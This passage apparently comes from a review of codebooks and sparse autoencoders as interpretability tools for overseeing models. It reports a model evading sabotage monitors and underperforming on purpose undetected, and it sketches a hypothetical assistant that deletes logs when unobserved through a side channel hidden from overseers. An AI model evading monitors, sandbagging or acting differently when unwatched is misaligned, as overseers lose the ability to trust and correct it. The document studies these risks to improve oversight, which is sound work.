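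*VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds explicit pressure for image and text representations to agree. It first aligns image and text vectors by cosine similarity, then passes both through an encoder that computes weights from distances. Two vectors that lie 0.1 apart can't differ by more than 0.1 in their distance to any third point, so similar images and texts get similar weights. A separate decoder for each modality then rebuilds the original vectors. Shen and colleagues report that aligning images and text through these entries improved classification and reduced hallucination, but these gains don't establish that the entries' names are right.

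Sharing a dictionary does not ensure that both modalities use its entries. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* trained autoencoders on four models and found that most entries responded mainly to one modality, although many of their directions were not specific to that modality. The paper therefore also looks for pairs of entries, one for images and one for text, that point in similar directions and are active together. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) instead adds a penalty that encourages each entry to have similar strength in both modalities. The assumption behind this penalty is about average strength, so an entry that responds to dogs in images and rivers in text could satisfy it. Overall code frequencies have the same weakness.

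### Taking a name from images to text

Suppose a researcher looks at the images that most strongly activate an entry and names it "cat". They can test the name on text by encoding captions without their photographs and predicting which ones will activate the entry. Suppose 50 of 1,000 captions mention cats. If the entry is active on 60 captions, and 45 of those mention cats, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Choosing captions at random would give a precision of 5%. Testing captions about dogs would show whether "animal" is a better name, and repeating the test with names shuffled among entries would show how often a match arises by chance.

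Recall matters because an entry can have a good name and still miss most mentions of the concept it names. To show that the name also describes something the model uses, the researcher would have to change the entry's weight while the model reads text and predict the effect. *SCoCCA* (2026) takes a step in this direction by removing and swapping concepts and then testing a small classifier on the result.

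#### SPARC's named entries

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tried a looser version of the text test. They named an entry after the most common label among its top 50 examples if that label covered more than 30% of them. They then measured which words in a caption contributed most to the entries with a given name. The word "cat" contributed most to entry 279, the cat entry, which also highlighted the cat in the photograph. Entries named "tiger" did not respond to a caption about bananas.

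These are selected examples, and the group pooled entries named in any stream, so the names did not come from images alone. The rule also failed for common objects. It named more than 500 entries "person" and nearly 300 "car", and some of these responded to examples that contained neither. Because the threshold was 30%, a name can be wrong for most of an entry's examples.

The group also tested the opposite direction, from a word to a place in an image. They gave CLIP's text encoder the name of an object and used the shared entries to highlight the matching region in DINOv2, which has no text encoder. The average overlap with the correct region was 0.143, close to the 0.157 for CLIP's own image and text encoders and above the 0.100 for the universal sparse autoencoder. SPARC without joint selection scored 0.129, so the large gap in Jaccard similarity again had little practical effect.

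The highlighted regions were much less reliable for details and backgrounds. In a photograph of a bedroom, "wall", "lamps" and "pillows" all highlighted the bed and its pillows. "Grass" highlighted a dog. A name may therefore transfer well enough to find the main object but not its parts or surroundings.

#### Checking names across a whole dictionary

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each entry from the words that activate it most, out of a vocabulary of 98,619, and compares those words with the top images from a sample of 80,000. The paper reports a close match for most entries, but top examples still need careful reading. For the entry named "British", a name that fits both lists, the top images include currency, buildings and food, while the top words are mostly names of cities. A person who saw only the words might have named the entry "British cities" and wrongly predicted its images.

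Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) report the most systematic check in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representations of image patches and words. For each entry, one language model described the image regions that activated it. Another summarised these descriptions and the activating text separately, then judged whether the two summaries agreed.

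Liao and colleagues also trained a structured version. It groups neighbouring, related patches into regions, then encourages each entry to respond within one region and patches in the same region to share entries. The table leaves out the few entries for which the language model found no clear meaning in either modality. The columns headed "consistent, of all" give the product of the two reported rates.

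| Layer | Ordinary: both modalities (%) | Consistent, of these (%) | Consistent, of all (%) | Structured: both modalities (%) | Consistent, of these (%) | Consistent, of all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 | 29.4 | 22.7 | 72.1 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 32.7 | 25.2 | 48.2 | 36.6 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 | 32.2 | 21.9 | 40.4 | 34.8 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 54.9 | 31.9 | 17.5 |

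Most entries had a recognisable meaning in both modalities, but the two meanings agreed for only about a third of them, even though any consistency score above zero counted as agreement. A researcher who named one of these entries from images and applied the name to text would therefore usually be wrong.

Entry 602 responds to the same concept, dogs, in both images and text. Entry 47247 responds to pugs in images but to the word "umpire" in text, and entry 5659 responds to city skylines in images but to descriptions of Pomeranian dogs in text. For both mismatched entries, the image examples and the text examples each look coherent on their own, so the mismatch is visible only when the two lists are compared.

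The structured version raised the rate of agreement at every layer, by up to 4.3 points. But it also made more entries specific to images (58.1% at layer 15, up from 27.2%), so the share of all entries with a consistent meaning fell at three of the four layers. The rate of agreement may have risen partly because the structured version lost entries that had appeared in both modalities for poor reasons. That would still help someone deciding which names to trust.

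The low rates may also overstate the problem. The text came from one-sentence captions written by a language model, which leave out most of what an image shows. The captions might not mention a particular texture, for example, so the strongest text examples for its entry could be accidental. Longer descriptions that include the visual details behind each proposed name would help distinguish entries that have a different meaning in text from those that lacked relevant captions.

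## Testing whether codes would help human overseers

Developers oversee their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable broadly deployed model, reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor did and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, but OpenAI concludes that auditors also need methods that go beyond written reasoning.

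Codes could provide such a method if they met four requirements, each of which researchers can test.

The information that drives the model's behaviour has to pass through the codes. To test whether it does, researchers can leave the codes unchanged, replace everything else that reaches the output with values that don't depend on the input, and count how often the output stays the same.

Changing a code should also have the effect its name implies. The researcher has to write down the expected effect before making the change, including what should stay the same, and compare the result with the results of changing randomly chosen codes. The code swaps in the finite-state machine experiment came close to this standard, because Tamkin and colleagues knew in advance what the model should predict after each swap.

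Codes would help overseers only if people can name them in ways that hold on new examples. To test this, one group can name each code from some of its examples, and a second group can use only the names to predict which unseen inputs will select it. People shown word clouds from CLVQ-VAE matched a model's output 78% of the time, but they were guessing a label, not predicting which inputs would select a code.

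Finally, the names given to codes must stay accurate after retraining and on unfamiliar inputs. After retraining, researchers can pair each old code with the new code whose inputs overlap most with its own, then check whether the old name predicts when the new code appears. Unfamiliar inputs need a separate test because an ordinary codebook assigns a code to every input, however poor the match. With codes at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), for example, the vectors (0.9, 0.2) and (9, 2) are both assigned to (1, 0). An overseer who sees only the code's name can't tell that the second vector is more than eight units away from it.

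### Information that goes around the codes

Many of the systems described so far leave a continuous path beside the codes.

| System | What can go around the codes |
|---|---|
| Cross-modal code matching | A continuous summary of the recording, which achieves nearly the same retrieval score without any codes |
| DCID and CoDAAR | Continuous features of each modality, which reach the decoder but not the transfer classifier |
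| Shared Semantic Codebook Distillation | Everything, since the final classifier uses 2,048 continuous numbers and no codes |
| SpeechT5 | About 90% of the encoder's outputs at each training step |
| Codebook Features, 410M model | The outputs of the feedforward blocks |
| CLVQ-VAE | The encoder's unquantised outputs, which the decoder can read, and all of the original model's computation |
| Steerling-8B | A residual path beside the named concepts |

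These paths often serve a purpose, such as carrying a dog's coat colour in DCID. They become a problem when someone treats the codes as a full account of what the system does.

Suppose a coding assistant deletes a log file whenever a score is above zero. A code correctly named "told to keep records" contributes −1 to the score when it is active and +1 when it isn't. A continuous path adds 3 if the model detects that nobody is checking its work, and nothing otherwise. In a supervised test, only the code affects the score, and switching it on saves the file, as an overseer would expect from its name. When the model detects that nobody is checking, the score is 2 or 4, so the assistant deletes the file whether or not the code is active. The supervised test therefore doesn't show the overseer how the assistant behaves when unchecked, even though the code is correctly named and does affect the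 score.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts such as "whiskers" and "tail" and use them to choose an answer such as "cat". Many of these models add a side channel that carries information the concepts leave out. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model depends on this channel. Debot and Marra replace the side channel's value for each input with one drawn from its average distribution over the training data, then compare the resulting prediction with the normal one. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions match. Leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, but penalizing differences between the two predictions during training reduced this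 reliance substantially.

A model may need its side channel even when the concepts contain everything the task requires. If the answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the concepts can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. A model whose final step is a simple, readable weighted sum would therefore have to send part of the answer through the side channel.

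A high score can still mislead overseers. If an assistant behaves normally in 990 cases out of 1,000 and its codes contain no information about the other ten, predictions from the codes alone could agree with the full model 99% of the time, so researchers would need to calculate the score separately for the rare cases. The margin of error is also wider than Debot and Marra suggest. For a score of 60% on 1,000 examples, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

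Side channels also weaken corrections. In the model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept leaves the side channel at its old value, so the answer may not change. Training switches the whole side channel off at random, which encourages the model to use the concepts where it can. An operator can also switch it off after training to see which answers change.

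Removing the side channel isn't always enough. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that continuous concept values, such as probabilities, can carry information about other concepts or the answer. A reader would treat probabilities of 0.91 and 0.93 as the same, but a network can use the difference. A hard choice of code removes this detail, which is an advantage of codebooks over soft assignment and the continuous weights of a sparse autoencoder.

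### The IRIS study

IRIS, a game-playing agent from 2022, has a world model that predicts what the game will show next. The world model receives each image only as a set of codes, so it nearly meets the requirement that information pass through the codes. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those codes correspond to recognisable things.

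They trained IRIS, with a codebook of 512 codes, on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and recorded 127,434 steps of play over 714 episodes. To see what a code responds to, they masked the other codes and applied Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's gradients and activations to estimate which regions of an image matter most. This gave a heat map for every code that IRIS selected. They dropped about 90% of the maps because they were zero everywhere. The remaining 205,231 maps cover 477 codes but average only about 1.6 per step of play.

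The group then cropped each image to the regions highlighted in its heat map. ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, turned every crop into a vector. A code's consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of its crops and their mean. This measure can be high even for a code with two meanings. If half of a code's crops gave the vector (1, 0) and half gave (0, 1), the mean would be (0.5, 0.5) and the consistency 0.71. The researchers therefore compared each code's consistency with that of randomly chosen crops.

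Most codes scored barely higher than the random crops. A handful were fairly consistent, including codes for grass, water, stone and the numbers in the player's inventory, though these had exceptions too. Among the ten highest-scoring codes with at least 500 crops, only a few formed clear clusters, and some formed more than one. Eaton and colleagues conclude that vector quantisation alone doesn't make a world model interpretable. Because they tested one agent in one game, their results show that discrete codes can be unreadable, but not how often this happens.

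### Whether the codes or the reading method failed

The group's explanation is that training doesn't require a code to stand for one object. IRIS learns to rebuild the image from all its codes together, and each vector the encoder produces can depend on the entire image. A tree can therefore affect several codes, and a single code can record parts of several objects.

The reading method could also be at fault, since it returns nothing for nine codes out of ten and may be missing a lot. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative contributions, and masking the other codes gives the decoder an input unlike any it received in training. ResNet50 was trained on photographs and may not distinguish the coarse graphics of a game well. Scoring crops of known objects, such as water, would have shown whether the measure can detect consistency, but the paper reports no such check. No people scored the crops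 either. A code for danger might respond to both zombies and lava, which a person could name but an image classifier would probably count as inconsistent.

Researchers could separate these explanations in Crafter by comparing the codes directly with the game's record of what occupies each square, instead of using heat maps. No direct reply to the study appears to have done this.

Codes may have clear meanings only in combination. Eaton and colleagues examined the two pairs of codes that most often appeared together and found that each code was extremely consistent in those images. But every joint appearance of one pair came from a single episode, in which neighbouring frames look alike, and each pair occurred in only about 0.1% of observations. A codebook of 512 codes also has 130,816 possible pairs, far more than a person could inspect.

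In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such combinations in image generators. They trained a network to predict an image's class from its grid of codes. Its first guess among 1,000 classes was right for 53% of generated images, so the codes together contain a lot of information about the subject. They then used the network to find the codes that matter most for each class. They argue that counting the most frequent codes works less well because these often represent background such as sky.

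They checked the selection by hiding the parts of an image that belong to the chosen codes and measuring how much other classifiers' confidence fell, compared with hiding random parts. This shows that the method finds important regions, but not what the codes mean, since hiding a dog's face would lower confidence whatever its codes meant. Counting codes also exposed bias, which is more useful to an overseer. When the prompt asked only for a doctor, codes associated with white doctors appeared 8.55 times per image and codes associated with black doctors 2.32 times. Finding this didn't require naming any codes, but the overseer has to trust the network that reads them. A network can use codes that people can't understand, as GPT-3.5 did with LQAE's word strings.

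Codes for text can also depend on their neighbours. In *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters to compress passages into codes from a list of about 8,000. The same code can produce different text in different passages, because the model interprets it together with the surrounding codes. The text around each code's occurrences had an average similarity of 0.75, which they take as evidence of structured reuse. They give no score for randomly chosen passages for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that similarity comes from the codes. They stress that they don't claim a fixed meaning for each code.

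A different design uses image patches as codes, so anyone can see what each code looks like. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) describes a 2025 method of this kind, which adds a patch to the codebook only if it differs enough from those already there. Tests are still needed to show what the world model does with each code.

Individual codes in IRIS are probably hard to name with any method, because nothing in the training pushes the network to separate objects. The heat maps are too incomplete to show how hard the codes are to name.

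### Controls with untrained models

Even a tidy set of names may reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of the same models with random parameters. A language model described 100 features per autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the feature.

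In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. The random models probably scored well because even a random network gives repeated occurrences of a word similar activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "river" even if the network has learned nothing about rivers. However, the random models' features responded mostly to one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

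The experiment didn't include codebooks, but a codebook fitted to an untrained model would probably produce tidy word lists for the same reason. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* measures how many of a code's words come from texts with the same label, and compares the result with codes that ignore the labels. An overseer would also need to compare it with the score of a codebook fitted to an untrained model.

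### Letting people inspect and correct codes

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) presents a system designed so that people can correct it. An existing network, SysBinder, first separates an image into objects and divides each object's vector into blocks, which tend to represent separate properties such as shape or colour. A clustering method then groups the vectors in each block into numbered concepts. For each block, a new object gets the concept of the nearest stored vector. At most 16 codes thus replace the 2,048 continuous numbers in an object's vector, although the continuous vectors stay available for tasks that need them.

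A person can look at examples of a concept, compare two concepts, or swap one for another and see how the rebuilt image changes. They can also merge, delete or add concepts. In one trained system, a block for colour had two concepts for purple, which a user could merge, and another concept whose meaning was unclear.

The researchers tested corrections on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of simple objects replace the digits. All objects that stand for the same digit share properties, such as being yellow spheres. The system has to learn which properties go with each digit from a few example pictures and then pass the digits to an ordinary Sudoku solver. A single misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

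| Properties that matter | Examples per digit | No correction | Corrected by GPT-4 | Corrected by a simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 1 | 6.1 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| Shape and colour | 10 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 70.1 |
| Shape, colour, size and material | 3 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 36.2 |
| Shape, colour, size and material | 10 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 49.0 |

The "human" corrections came from a decision tree, a simple classifier that learned to predict the objects' true properties from the codes. The researchers deleted the concepts that had little importance in the tree. A real user would have to judge from pictures, without the correct labels. GPT-4 did work from pictures, and with ten examples per digit its corrections made the results worse because it removed or merged too many useful concepts. The results also varied widely across the three trained systems, with standard deviations of 20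 to 37 points in the last row. The experiment shows that well-informed corrections can help, but it did not test whether people would make them.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on images in which a group of objects was always grey. It scored 99.2% on similar images but 79.3% when the objects could have any colour. Correcting the code by setting the concepts for grey to zero, then retraining the classifier, recovered more of the lost accuracy than training the classifier to avoid grey in its explanations. The researchers showed this on only one trained system.

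The classifier's rules were harder to read. For the class "large, grey cube", the most important codes were interpreted as "a large gray object", which leaves out the shape. The interpretations for the other two classes also left out one property each. The classifier may actually have ignored those properties, since two properties were enough to tell the three classes apart. Changing the missing property in new images would show whether it did.

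*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) offers a useful design for a direct test of naming. Its 72 participants each answered 18 questions about concepts that models had learned without concept labels. They picked the odd one out of five images, chose a further image that matched four examples, and named a concept in one or two words. The matching question comes close to testing a concept on a new example. Researchers could use the same questions for a codebook, with a codebook from an untrained model as a control. The questions don't test whether a concept affects the model's behaviour, so researchers would need to combine them with predicted edits. No study seems to have let people correct a codebook and then measured whether the model changed as they intended.

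### The gap in size and behaviour

Tamkin and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model to compute through codes. GPT-3.5 is more than 400 times larger, based on the 175 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues list for it, and OpenAI has since released several more capable generations. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra doesn't give a parameter count, so an exact comparison with current models isn't possible. Researchers have fitted codebooks to trained models somewhat larger than Tamkin and colleagues' model, such as Llama-2-7B, but those models don't compute through the codes.

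The difference in behaviour may matter more than the difference in size. OpenAI reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Codebook studies have looked for concepts such as months, football and the tone of film reviews. A model with 410 million parameters is unlikely to be capable of hiding a plan, so even perfect codes for it would not show whether codes can reveal one. A more relevant test would fit a codebook to a larger open model that researchers had trained to underperform on a secret cue, and measure whether people reading the codes could tell when the model was underperforming.
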